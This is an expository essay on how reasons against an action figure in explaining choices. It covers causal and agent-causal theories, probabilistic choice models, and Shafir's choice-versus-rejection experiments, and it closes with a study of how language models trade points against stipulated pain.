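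If the donkey deliberates about both piles, the second one very likely affects the timing, because deliberation usually takes longer when there is more to consider. Ruben replies with cases in which the donkey sees which pile is better without consciously deliberating. But even then the donkey may have to look from one pile to the other, which would take a moment longer than if there were only one. Experiments on response times could measure how large such delays are.

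But a delay alone doesn't show that a con-reason affected the decision as a reason. If the phone had rung while Mara was reading the invitation, it would also have delayed her answer, but the ringing would not have been a reason against going. It would be better evidence if the delay, or the choice itself, depended on how much weight she gives the consideration.

Payton relies mainly on evidence of this second kind. He considers an argument that only pro-reasons explain what people do. In his example, he works on his paper despite having reasons to nap. Without those reasons he would still have worked, but without his reasons to work he would have done something else, so his action seems to depend only on his reasons to work. He replies that this compares only having a reason with lacking it, whereas a person who deliberates also asks how much each reason counts. If he had been somewhat less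 keen to finish the draft and somewhat more tired, he would probably have napped. His action therefore depends on how strong his con-reasons are, even if it doesn't depend on whether he has them.

Mara's case has the same structure. With a weight of 7 for the meeting and 4 for the concert, she goes to the meeting, as she would if there were no concert. The concert still matters, because if we raised its weight step by step, she would stay at home once it passed 7. We miss this if we compare only the cases with and without the concert.

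| Weight of the meeting | Weight of the concert | What Mara does |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Goes |
| 7 | 4 | Goes |
| 7 | 6 | Goes, perhaps after more thought |
| 7 | 9 | Stays |

Payton therefore concludes that Ruben's supposed cases don't give us a con-reason that motivates an action but has no causal bearing on it. If the donkey would behave differently when the second pile was more attractive, this is evidence that the pile helps to explain its choice, but it is equally good evidence that the pile is causally relevant. If the donkey would behave in the same way however attractive the second pile was, we have no reason to think that the pile motivated it.

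According to Payton, a desire to nap inclines someone away from working on his paper as strongly as it inclines him towards a nap, so the strength of the desire matters to whether he keeps working. This is Payton's reply to another possible objection, that the desire can only push him towards napping and so can't be a cause of his working.

Dependence on strength is a useful test, but it counts too many concerns as outweighed reasons. Almost anything Mara cares about would have kept her at home if she had cared about it enough. If losing a day of holiday had been a disaster for her, she would have declined, but this doesn't mean that she accepted in spite of losing it. Payton partly deals with this by excluding changes in strength that would require the world to be drastically different. But he doesn't say exactly where the limits lie, and a mild concern that Mara ignored may need less strengthening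 to change her mind than a serious one that she considered and found heavily outweighed. The test therefore works best for reasons that we already know she took into account.

### Influence without causing

Even where the test works, it may not show that the con-reason *caused* the action. Suppose very heavy rain sends water over the top of a dam and floods the valley below. Whether the valley flooded depended on the height of the dam, because a higher dam would have held the water back. But we would say that the valley flooded because of the rain and in spite of the dam, and it would be odd to list the dam among the causes.

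The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* uses "causation" for a relation between things such as droughts, famines and car crashes, and "influence" for a relation between variables, which can take different values. The height of the dam is a variable that influences whether there is a flood, although the dam didn't cause the flood. Similarly, the weight Mara gives to the concert can influence whether she accepts, even if neither the concert nor her desire to hear it causes her acceptance. Ruben asks about reasons as states or events, whereas Payton's evidence is about their strength, so each could be right about his own question.

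Payton says that a causal theorist can treat con-reasons either as causes of the action or as information about what did cause it. If we know how high the dam was, we can infer from the flood how much rain there must have been. Similarly, if we know how much Mara wanted to hear the concert, we can infer from her acceptance how strongly the meeting must have attracted her. On this approach, her con-reason belongs in a causal explanation of what she did even though it was not one of the causes.

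Ruben accepts part of this too, granting that having a con-reason makes a person less likely to do something, even when she does it anyway. Mara might have been 95 per cent likely to accept without the concert and only 80 per cent likely with it. But he denies that this dependence must be causal. Some dependence isn't causal. Whether Mara is the tallest person in a room depends on how tall the others are, but nobody's height causes her to be the tallest. Which of her reasons is weightier depends on their weights in the same non-causal way.

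It is harder to see how her action could depend on her con-reason without any causal connection. Accepting the invitation is a later event that involves changes in her body, such as her fingers moving as she types a reply. If she becomes more or less likely to make these movements as the strength of one of her desires changes, we would normally conclude that the desire influences the movements. Ruben would need to explain why it doesn't in this case. He doesn't offer an alternative account, and says only that reasons might be psychological states without effects or might not be states or events at all.

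Davidson's proposal needs a change to allow for con-reasons. If the concert, or the strength of Mara's wish to hear it, had a causal influence on her decision, we can't say that she acted for every reason that influenced it. We have to add that the reasons she acted for also favoured what she did. Gwen's two reasons for ending her uncle's life support both favour what she does, but a difference in causal influence can still separate the one she acts on from the other, as Davidson wanted.

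Milton's Satan, whom Payton mentions, might seem to break this rule when he declares, "Evil, be thou my good". If Satan did something because it was evil, and still took its being evil to count against it, he would be acting *because of* a con-reason and not in spite of it. But his words suggest that he now sees evil as counting in favour of an action, which would make it a pro-reason for him. Someone who really acted for a reason that she took only to count against her action would be much harder to understand than someone who gives in to temptation, because the tempted person at least sees something attractive in what she does.

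## Do reasons settle a choice or only make it likelier?

Ruben accepts that a con-reason can make an action less likely, as when the concert lowers the chance that Mara will accept the invitation from 95 to 80 per cent. This could mean any of three things.

The claim that reasons make a choice likelier might only be about an observer's confidence. An organiser who knows that Mara wants to meet her colleague expects her to accept, and becomes less sure on hearing about the concert. But a false rumour of a concert would lower his confidence just as much, so we may learn nothing from the change about how Mara decides.

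It might instead be about an objective chance. Shortly before she decides, Mara would then have an 80 per cent chance of accepting, regardless of what anyone knew about her, just as an atom may have a certain chance of decaying in the next hour. Her reasons would affect this chance, but she could still decline even if her reasons were exactly the same.

Or her reasons might determine what she does, so that "80 per cent" expresses only our ignorance. Anyone who knew that the meeting had a weight of 7 for her and the concert 4 would be certain that she was going to accept.

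It is hard to tell from what people do whether their reasons settle a choice or only make it likelier. Anton discusses a 1972 study in which Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some phone booths, then had an actor drop papers near each caller. Of the callers who found a dime, 87.5 per cent helped pick up the papers, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Critics have challenged the study, but even if the figures are right, they are frequencies in a group. Each person who found a dime may have had an 87.5 per cent chance of helping, or seven in eight of them may have been certain to help and the rest certain not to.

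The dime also shows that a choice could be inevitable without the person's reasons settling it. Finding a dime is hardly a reason to help a stranger, but it may put someone in the mood to. Even if Mara's reasons, her mood and everything else about her together determine what she does, her reasons alone may only make one choice likelier. Conversely, reasons might sometimes settle a choice even if the world in general is not deterministic. Anton suggests this would be true of Martin Luther if he meant "Here I stand, I can do no other" literally, because nothing in him favoured doing anything else.

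Objective chance may even be compatible with determinism. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, argues against the common view that chances arise only when the fundamental laws of nature are indeterministic. If Emery is right, Mara might have a real 80 per cent chance of accepting even though the laws of physics already fix what she will do. But most of the philosophers discussed below ask whether she could have decided differently if everything up to that moment had been the same.

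### Because of some causes, despite others

Until the twentieth century, philosophers generally assumed that a cause must guarantee its effect. If so, reasons that leave a choice open can't be its causes. On a probabilistic theory of causation, a cause need only make its effect more likely, so even if reasons don't settle a choice, Davidson could still be right that they cause actions.

In *The Chances of Explanation*, Humphreys (1989) developed a theory of causal explanation that covers both deterministic and probabilistic causes. His main example, which also appears in his essay *Scientific Explanation*, is a man called Albert who died of bubonic plague after taking tetracycline. Untreated plague kills between 50 and 90 per cent of the people it infects, and antibiotics such as tetracycline reduce this to between 5 and 10 per cent. Albert therefore died *because of* the plague and *despite*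 the tetracycline, and it would be absurd to say that he died because of both.

Humphreys generalises this into a standard form for explanations:

Y occurred because of Φ, despite Ψ

Here Y is the event to be explained, Φ is a list of contributing causes and Ψ is a list of counteracting causes. Φ must contain at least one cause, but Ψ may be empty. Only the causes in Φ explain the event. Ψ shows whether they had to overcome any opposition. If we knew only that Albert had taken tetracycline, we would have no explanation of his death.

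Con-reasons fit into this form. Mara accepted because she would meet her colleague, despite the journey and the concert. Ruben assumed that if her con-reason was a state or event, it must cause something other than what she did, such as later regret. On Humphreys's view, it can make her acceptance itself less likely, just as the tetracycline made Albert's death less likely, so it doesn't need a separate effect. Payton wanted a complete explanation to include con-reasons, and Humphreys includes them without saying that Mara accepted because of the concert.

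We don't need exact probabilities to give such an explanation. In *Aleatory Explanations Expanded*, Humphreys holds that probability values are not explanatory. We only need to identify the causes and say whether each made the choice more or less likely. An explanation can be true but incomplete. If we later learn that Mara was worried about the storm, we can add this after "despite" without withdrawing anything.

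Humphreys uses the same "because of one thing and despite another" form for events that we have every reason to think are deterministic. The simplest model treats the Earth's angular momentum as constant. It is slightly greater than this model implies because of several influences, including the unevenness of the sun's gravitational field, and despite the friction of the tides. So when someone says she acted because of one thing and despite another, we can't infer that she might have done otherwise.

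The form also doesn't specify what makes a cause a con-reason. A headache on the morning the invitation arrived might have made Mara less likely to accept, though she never counted it against going. A teenager may sincerely count his parents' disapproval against going to a party, but be more likely to go because of it. To classify these cases correctly, we have to go by what the agent counts against the action, not by whether the cause makes the action less likely.

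Humphreys's view of causes raises a harder problem. He follows John Stuart Mill in holding that a genuine cause must work in the same way whatever the other circumstances. If it works only together with some further factor, the real cause is the combination. But the effect of a reason often depends on circumstances, as the effect of the colleague's presence on Mara depended on whether her old supervisor was coming too. Humphreys could say that the contributing cause is the colleague's presence *without the supervisor*. However, a full description of the cause might then have to mention everything that could have changed Mara's mind, which is far more than people mention when they give their reasons.

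### Reasons as influences on the agent

If Mara had an 80 per cent chance of accepting, we may still ask what made her accept. Timothy O'Connor answers that Mara did. He believes in agent causation, the view that when someone decides freely, the person herself causes her intention, rather than any state or event in her.

Buckareff's *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?* sets out O'Connor's 2009 version. O'Connor describes a person's power to form intentions as "a structured propensity". At any moment, each decision causally possible for her has an objective probability greater than 0 and less than 1. These probabilities change continuously as reasons and other influences act on her. Hearing about the concert could lower Mara's probability of accepting from 0.95 to 0.8. But no reason can raise it to 1 as long as declining remains causally possible.

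O'Connor explains the role of reasons with a distinction from Fred Dretske, which Murray describes in *O’Connor’s argument for indeterminism*. When someone presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing. The electrician who wired the bell is also partly responsible, because the press would have had no effect without the wiring. Dretske calls the electrician's work a "structuring" cause. For O'Connor, reasons are structuring causes, which shape what Mara is likely to decide but don't trigger her decision. He had earlier given reasons a smaller role. Buckareff writes in his review, *Timothy O'Connor, Persons & Causes*, that O'Connor's 2000 book defended a non-causal theory of how reasons explain actions.

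O'Connor also argues that nothing *could* trigger a free decision. When one billiard ball strikes another and sets it moving, we can cause that process only by causing the collision that starts it. A free decision starts with the agent. Because the agent is not an event, O'Connor thinks nothing can cause that part of the process, so nothing can cause her to cause her intention.

Murray doubts this. He asks why, if it is obvious that only events can be caused, it isn't equally obvious that only events can be causes. He concludes that O'Connor has simply defined the agent's power so that nothing can determine how she uses it. If Murray is right, O'Connor has described one way reasons could influence decisions without settling them, but hasn't shown that they work this way.

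We also can't tell from the probabilities which reason someone acted on. Martinez (2024), in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, sets out O'Connor's view that a person acts *on* a reason if it made her action more probable and she performed it. In Martinez's example, Juan is on a date when he sees someone collecting for UNICEF. Suppose his concern for people who are suffering raises the probability that he will donate from 0 to 0.8, and his wish to impress his date raises it from 0.8 to 0.8001. Juan completely disavows the second motive. If he donates, we should be able to say that the wish to impress his date didn't move him, but on O'Connor's view he acted on both reasons.

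O'Connor's stricter notion of acting *for* a reason requires that the person is aware of the reason and forms her intention for the sake of a goal it promotes. Juan could intend to donate in order to relieve suffering and not to impress anyone. Martinez objects that this goal is part of the intention Juan forms, so it can't explain why he formed it. If lightning starts a brush fire, no feature of the fire explains why the lightning started it. Ginet's account had a similar weakness, so Davidson's question of which reason a person acted on remains unanswered.

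### Is there anything left for the agent to do?

Buckareff's main objection is that Mara contributes nothing beyond what her powers and reasons contribute. Salt dissolves in water because it is soluble and water has the power to dissolve it. These two properties explain the dissolving, so we don't need to add that the salt itself also helped. Likewise, Mara can form an intention only because she has the power to decide and reasons for deciding. If these together produce the intention, there is nothing left for Mara herself to cause.

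He supports this with a principle adapted from Kim: if one thing produces an effect at a certain time, nothing distinct from it can also produce that effect then, unless the effect has two independent causes. The exception doesn't help O'Connor, because an independent cause could have produced the intention by itself, and Mara couldn't have produced anything without her powers.

One reply is that people, rather than their properties, do things. A power to decide is always somebody's power, and it only enables her to act. Buckareff agrees that powers can't exist without someone to have them. But he thinks the agent-causalist still has to explain how a person can produce an intention, and that the explanation can't really be about her properties. O'Connor might say that the power to decide is unlike other powers in this respect. Buckareff finds no good reason to believe in such an exception,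 though he admits that the question is ultimately empirical.

Martinez instead argues that the cause in agent causation can be an event, the agent's exercising her power at a certain time. The agent need not be a cause over and above all events, and he thinks this description loses nothing that matters to free will. He accepts most of what Buckareff says about causation but not the conclusion that agent causation is untenable. Martinez's view also fits Buckareff's own account, in which the power to decide works together with the agent's reasons. If Mara could have used that power differently with the same reasons, her reasons alone did not produce her intention.

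The reply makes agent causation less mysterious, but also less distinctive. Some philosophers believe that a person's reasons cause her decision without determining it, with no need for a special power. These philosophers can't explain why Mara, who had an 80 per cent chance of accepting, accepted this time instead of declining. But if Martinez says that Mara exercised her power to accept, we can also ask why she exercised it that way.

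### Nozick on giving reasons their weight

So far, Mara's reasons have had their weights before she decides. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick explores the idea that they sometimes don't. The lecture handout *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019) summarises his proposal. We don't decide whether a consideration is a reason, but its weight may be partly open. A person gives her reasons their weights in making up her mind, rather than discovering them. The weights are inexact but definite enough to put one option ahead.

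On this view, we can't say that the meeting weighs 7 and the concert 4 until Mara has decided. Her decision makes one of these reasons weightier, and that reason causes her action. The meeting causes her to go if she accepts, and the concert causes her to stay if she chooses it instead, but nothing determines beforehand which reason it will be.

Nozick also rejects O'Connor's view that each action has a fixed probability before the decision, so for him there may be no true answer to how likely Mara was to accept. People who know her can still often predict what she will do, because, as Nozick adds, the weights a person gives her reasons set a precedent for later decisions. If Mara has put colleagues before concerts, her friends have good grounds for expecting her to do so again.

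Such a decision may seem arbitrary. If nothing made the meeting weightier than the concert beforehand, Mara could just as well have given the concert more weight. Nozick replies that a decision may be "self-subsuming", meaning that the weights it gives also support giving those weights. Suppose that in accepting, Mara commits herself to giving most weight to whatever deepens her ties with other people. This principle favours the trip, and it also favours its own adoption, since living by it would deepen those ties.

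But a decision to stay at home could support itself in the same way. Mara could commit to giving most weight to whatever deepens her love of music, and living by that principle would presumably deepen it. Since both decisions support themselves, self-support can't make one less arbitrary than the other. The handout raises this problem of conflicting self-subsuming decisions, and Nozick came to doubt that self-subsumption was enough to make a decision non-arbitrary and gave up the proposal.

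The handout adds a further difficulty. If accepting a reason causes a person to act on it, we can ask what causes her to accept it. If nothing does, the decision depends on an uncaused event. If further reasons do, she must have given those reasons their weights too, and we can ask what caused her to do that.

Nozick's idea is more plausible if we limit it to choices in which the reasons are nearly equal or hard to compare. A person torn between two careers may well be deciding what to care about as much as discovering it. The idea is less convincing in Howard's case, because he can't make his fear of needles outweigh twenty years of life just by refusing the injections. Limiting the idea also makes the arbitrariness less troubling, since the person already has good reason for whichever option she chooses.

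### Luck

O'Connor and Nozick agree that Mara could have declined even if her reasons had been exactly the same, which leads to the best-known objection to their views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates it with someone who decides to steal. If there was a chance, right up to the moment of choice, that he would decide otherwise, then in some possible world exactly like ours until that moment, he doesn't steal. Nothing about him before the decision explains the difference between the two worlds, so it seems to be a matter of luck, and he doesn't seem responsible for his decision.

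One response is to put the indeterminism earlier in deliberation. Mele describes a view in which it is undetermined which of a person's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates, but once she has judged what is best, that judgement may determine what she decides. On this view, Mara's reasons would settle her choice, but whether she remembered the concert would be partly a matter of chance. She would have no less control as a result, because Mele limits the indeterminism to beliefs whose coming to mind she wouldn't control even if determinism were true.

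The encyclopedia raises an objection to Mele's view. People who think free will is incompatible with determinism usually hold that a decision isn't up to someone if events outside her control determine it. Yet on Mele's view, a free decision may follow inevitably from thoughts she didn't choose to have. Those who accept this might as well accept that free will is compatible with determinism.

Anton defends the view that a free decision can remain open until the person makes it, although she doesn't commit herself to it. She introduces the term "enough-reason" for a reason that a person could act on, given her circumstances and the laws of nature, but that doesn't guarantee she will. Not all reasons are enough-reasons. Gwen's inheritance, for example, is a reason to end her uncle's life support, but she would never act on it. It might become an enough-reason if kidnappers threatened to kill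 her daughter unless she paid a ransom.

In the fullest version of the story, the kidnappers want the ransom for Gwen's daughter by morning, and Gwen can get the money in time only if her uncle dies now. But he is the only matching heart donor for her son, who needs a transplant and can't reach the hospital for more than a day. Gwen has enough reason to end her uncle's treatment and enough reason to continue it. If she ends it, her reason is to save her daughter. That explains her choice, even though saving her son is just as good a reason and she could act on it instead.

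A critic will ask why Gwen acted on one reason rather than the other. Anton replies that the critic is demanding a further reason for acting on a reason, which Anton calls the "reason-reason fallacy", and is also begging the question by assuming that a reason can explain an action only if it rules out every alternative. We can explain why Gwen ended the treatment, and this also explains why she didn't continue it, since she couldn't do both. Anton thinks there is nothing more to explain.

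She says the same about unlikely choices. Amber has a 0.75 probability of doing her philosophy reading, which she thinks is best, and a 0.25 probability of watching television, which would be more fun. Anton says that if Amber watches television, the 0.25 probability explains her choice, just as a physicist might cite a probability of 0.25 to explain why an atom decayed. Humphreys's version seems better here, because Amber would have had the same 0.25 probability of watching television even if she had done her reading. She watched television because it was fun, even though she thought the reading was more important.

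Anton's argument works against the charge that an undetermined choice must be made for no reason, because Gwen and Amber both have intelligible reasons for what they do. But it doesn't fully answer the luck objection. Thomas Nagel had already noticed that someone's reasons could make either of two choices intelligible without explaining why she made one rather than the other. Anton accepts this. She thinks believers in undetermined free choice can't explain the difference and shouldn't try to. Critics remain dissatisfied because, although we may accept a chance explanation of why an atom decayed, we don't hold the atom responsible for it.

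Determinists can say that something always explains the difference, but it need not be a reason. Anton points out that if determinism is true, a complete description of her mind when she was three, including her wish to pet the dog, was sufficient for her to search the web for colleges ten years later. That description would rule out every alternative, but we couldn't learn from it what she saw in going to college.

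## How can a change in the probability of choice be calculated and measured?

Sinhababu's formula gave Mara a net force of +3 for going, which fell to +1 when she heard about the storm. On his theory, she goes in both cases. If reasons only make a choice more likely, we need a rule for converting net force into probability. The arithmetic is the same whether that probability is an objective chance or only reflects what an observer doesn't know.

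The most common choice is the logit rule. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a general version in 1959, and in the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed it into a method for predicting choices such as how people will travel to work. For two options it is:

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−net force / *s*))

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and *s* is the amount of noise. Noise is everything that makes the choice vary while the reasons stay the same.

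| Net force | P(go) if *s* = 1 | P(go) if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +7 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| +5 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| +3 (Mara before the news) | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| +1 (Mara after the news) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As *s* approaches 0, the rule turns into Sinhababu's, because even a tiny positive force makes it practically certain that Mara goes. As *s* grows, every probability moves towards 0.5 and her reasons matter less. Only the ratio of force to noise affects the result, so doubling all her strengths leaves the probabilities unchanged if the noise doubles too. If the noise stays the same, someone who cares twice as much about everything will choose more predictably.

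The worry about the storm, which has a size of 2, lowers the probability of going from 0.95 to 0.73. If the net force without the worry had been +7, the same worry would have lowered the probability only from 0.999 to 0.993. With *s* = 1, the worry divides the odds of going by about 7.4 in both cases, whether they start at 20 to 1 or at 1,097 to 1. Someone may therefore take a con-reason just as seriously in an easy decision as in a close one, although it hardly ever changes what she does in the easy one.

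We can also calculate the strength of a reason from the change in probability. If the concert lowers Mara's probability of accepting from 95 to 80 per cent, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 4 to 1, which means the con-reason has a size of 1.56. If she had been evenly divided without it, the same concert would have lowered her probability from 50 to 17 per cent. So choice frequencies can measure how strong a consideration is, but only relative to the noise.

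Luce and McFadden understood the noise differently. Luce treated choice itself as probabilistic. In McFadden's model, each person picks the option best for her, but the economist observes only some of what she cares about, and the noise represents the rest. The same curve fits both descriptions, so we can't tell from a good fit whether Mara could have chosen differently with the same reasons.

With more than two options, each option's probability is proportional to exp(score / *s*). After the news about the storm, going scored 2 for Mara, declining 1 and the video link 3. With *s* = 1, their probabilities are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Going is still 2.7 times as likely as declining, as it was before the organisers offered the link.

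This constant ratio causes trouble when two options are almost the same. Suppose there is no link, but two equally good trains leave five minutes apart. If we count each train as an option, the rule raises Mara's probability of going from 0.73 to 0.84, although the second train gives her hardly any more reason to go. Economists deal with this by grouping similar options together. Anyone who uses the rule has to decide what counts as a separate option before calculating.

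### Decisions that take time

The logit rule gives only the probability of a decision, but the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, also gives the time the decision takes. In this model, a running total starts at 0 when Mara begins to deliberate. It drifts steadily in the direction her reasons favour, while random jolts push it up and down. She accepts if it reaches an upper bound and declines if it reaches a lower one. In a choice like Mara's, the total represents how far she currently leans towards going, while in perceptual tasks it represents evidence, such as evidence about which way most of the dots on a screen are moving.

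In this model, Hobbes's last appetite or aversion is whichever one carries the total over a bound. If the bounds are at equal distances above and below the starting point, the results are:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × drift × bound / noise²))

mean time = (bound / drift) × tanh(drift × bound / noise²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. If we set the bounds to +1 and −1, the noise to 1 and the drift to half the net force, the first formula becomes the logit rule with *s* = 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

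| Net force | P(accept) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| +7 | 0.999 | 0.29 |
| +5 | 0.993 | 0.39 |
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The news about the storm therefore makes Mara less likely to accept and also slows her down, from 0.60 to 0.92 on average.

On this model, haste may be one source of the noise in the logit rule. A hasty person can have the same reasons as a careful one, with the same strengths, and still follow them less reliably. Suppose Mara is in a hurry and settles for bounds at +0.5 and −0.5. Her probabilities of accepting are then 0.82 before the news and 0.62 after it, the same as if *s* were 2, and she takes only 0.21 and 0.24 units of time to decide.

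The top two rows of the table bear on Ruben's dispute with Payton about con-reasons that seem to make no difference to what someone does. When a con-reason of size 2 reduces the net force from 7 to 5, it changes the choice in only about 6 cases in 1,000, but it increases the average decision time by more than a third. If people decide in roughly this way, a con-reason that they weigh at all will usually affect how long they take to decide, even if it almost never changes the choice. Ruben imagined a donkey that would have set off at exactly the same moment without the second pile of hay. On this model, that could happen on a single occasion, because the jolts vary, but it couldn't happen in general.

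This doesn't refute Ruben, since he could deny that the model describes deliberation. To test the prediction, we would need many similar decisions, because one slow decision may be due to chance. We would also have to vary the con-reason while keeping everything else the same, because a weaker pro-reason would cause the same delay.

In the simple model, the drift is 0 whether Mara doesn't care about the trip or is badly torn about it, a weakness shared by any single total. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's decision field theory can better represent the difference. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002) recount that it began as a model of conflict between approach and avoidance, without any randomness, and that its inventors soon made it probabilistic. According to Townsend and Busemeyer, in *Decision Making*, the theory predicts how the probability of choosing each option changes during deliberation.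 Much of the noise in the theory comes from shifts of attention. Mara leans towards going while she thinks of her colleague and away from it while she thinks of the train. Her preference swings widely if she is torn and hardly moves if she doesn't care.

Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, base the theory on psychological principles of approach and avoidance. One, from older research on conflict in animals, is that attraction and aversion both grow as the animal gets closer to a goal, but aversion grows faster. Mele's case of Alex, who stops with the knife close to his palm, shows how this could work. Suppose that at a distance *d* from cutting himself, the force of his attraction to becoming blood brothers is 8 − *d*, and the force of his aversion to the cut is 10 − 2*d*. At a distance of 5, the attraction is 3 and the aversion is 0, so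 the knife moves closer. At 2 the forces are equal, and at 1 the aversion is stronger, 8 to 7. So Alex starts and then stops, even if he never changes his mind about what is best. If many aversions behave like this, we can't represent each of them by a single fixed number from the first thought of an action to its completion.

### Choosing and rejecting

These models assume that the strengths are the same however someone asks the question. If Mara has to pick one of two invitations, it should make no difference whether the organisers ask her which one she accepts or which one she turns down. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, predicted that the question would matter, because pros count for more when people choose and cons when they reject. He called this "compatibility" between an option's features and the response.

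In Shafir's best-known problem, people imagine serving on the jury in a custody case. Parent A has average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travels a lot for work, has an extremely active social life and has minor health problems. Shafir called an option like Parent B "enriched", because it has more good features and more bad ones, and an option like Parent A "impoverished".

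Of the people asked which parent they would award custody to, 64 per cent chose Parent B. Of a separate group asked which parent they would deny custody to, 55 per cent also chose Parent B. If the wording made no difference, these figures should add up to about 100 per cent, but they add up to 119. Under the logit rule with *s* = 1, the net force in favour of Parent B was +0.58 when people awarded custody and −0.20 when they denied it. Shafir found the same kind of pattern in all eight of his problems.

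Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people online, using Shafir's original wording. Two problems gave results similar to his, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. The average effect size (Cohen's *d*) was −0.01, compared with 0.32 in the original. Three problems show how varied the results were. The figures are percentages of people who chose or rejected the enriched option.

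| Problem | 1993: chose | 1993: rejected | 1993: sum | 2021: chose | 2021: rejected | 2021: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64 | 55 | 119 | 54.3 | 47.5 | 101.8 |
| One of the lottery problems | 77 | 40 | 117 | 85.2 | 33.4 | 118.6 |
| Candidates in an election | 21 | 92 | 113 | 9.3 | 70.9 | 80.2 |

The team found more support for an alternative, Douglas Wedell's 1997 accentuation hypothesis. Wedell thought that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to *all* the differences between the options when they choose. They should therefore prefer the enriched option more strongly when choosing than when rejecting if it is better overall, and less strongly if it is worse. The 2021 results for the lottery and the election fit this prediction, because most people liked the enriched lottery and disliked the enriched candidate.

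*Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) discusses an even simpler explanation, that people are less careful when they reject. Suppose an option is better by a net force of +1, and the noise *s* is 1 for choosing and 2 for rejecting. Then 73 per cent of people choose it and 38 per cent reject it, which adds up to 111 per cent. The difference in noise produces the excess without any change in the weight of pros or cons. In the logit rule we can't distinguish this from accentuation, since multiplying all the forces by 2 has the same effect as halving the noise.

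This explanation fits the 2021 results well. In one lottery problem Ganzach describes, the enriched option offers a 60 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $5, while the alternative offers a 20 per cent chance of winning $50. The enriched lottery is worth $58 on average and the other only $10, yet in both problems with two lotteries, about a third of the people who had to give one up gave up the enriched one. Many of them may have made a mistake. We would expect the lottery figures in the table if the net force stayed the same and the noise was about 2.5 times as great when people rejected as when they chose. The same factor fits the election problem, although the other lottery problem suggests one closer to 2.

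However, noise can weaken a majority's preference until people are evenly divided, but it can't reverse the preference. In the 1993 custody problem, a majority awarded custody to Parent B, and 55 per cent denied it to Parent B. Only 170 people took part in total, so 55 per cent is not reliably more than half, and the apparent reversal may not be real.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, provide better evidence. They argue that Shafir's original descriptions no longer work because attitudes have changed. People in the original pilot tests saw "average working hours" and "reasonable rapport with the child" as neutral, but recent raters saw them as clearly positive. So Shafir and Cheek wrote a new custody problem using up-to-date ratings and gave it to 552 people. Of those asked to award custody, 71 per cent chose the enriched parent,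 as did 57 per cent of those asked to deny it. These figures add up to 128 per cent. In a second version, with 564 people, the total was 119 per cent.

If about half of the 552 people were asked to deny custody, a result of 57 per cent is fairly unlikely to come from an evenly divided group. Neither greater noise nor accentuation can explain it. The figure also seems too high to come from people misreading "deny" as "award", since more than half of them would have had to do so. Shafir and Cheek's result is therefore the best evidence that people sometimes give cons more weight when they reject. But the result concerns one kind of problem, and Shafir and Cheek chose the problem's features after seeing how people rated them. Nobody yet knows how often real decisions have this balance of good and bad features.

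Ganzach doesn't discuss this result and concludes that none of the studies with Shafir's design favours compatibility over accentuation. He proposes to test the two with enriched options that are *less* attractive than their alternatives. Compatibility predicts that people will prefer such an option more when choosing than when rejecting, and accentuation predicts the opposite. Shafir's election problem already had this form. In 1993, 21 per cent of people preferred the enriched candidate when choosing and 8 per cent when rejecting, which supports compatibility, but in 2021 the figures were 9 and 29 per cent, which supports accentuation.

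Shafir's claim is now limited to a tendency that may appear when options are carefully balanced, rather than a general rule about how people weigh pros and cons. This tendency only weakly supports a decision model with separate weights for positive and negative reasons, but it is a reason to check how a question was worded before inferring the strength of a desire from the answer.

### Points against pain

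Shafir had to compare groups because nobody can make the same decision fifty times without remembering the earlier ones. As with the callers who found a dime, a group's percentages don't show what any one person was likely to do. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word from a set of probabilities, because they can give it the same question any number of times with no record of its earlier answers.

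Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted a method from research on animals, which may, for example, put up with worse temperatures to get better food. They told nine language models to get as many points as possible in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. With no other conditions, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. In one experiment, the instructions added that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". In another, they added that picking 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers varied the intensity from 1 to 10, or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and "exhilarating" for pleasure, and ran each version 50 times.

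They then fitted a logit curve to the answers:

P(pick 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁ × intensity)))

The coefficient *β*₁ measures how sharply the answers change with intensity. For pain on the numerical scale, it was −2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by about 0.06. The multiplier was 0.2 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for the small model LLaMA 3.1-8b.

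The switch point, −*β*₀/*β*₁, measures how much pain offsets the extra point. It is the intensity at which the model is equally likely to pick 3 or not. Noise affects both coefficients in the same way, so it cancels out of the ratio. The coefficients alone don't measure the strength of an aversion, because a steep curve may come from little noise instead of a strong aversion.

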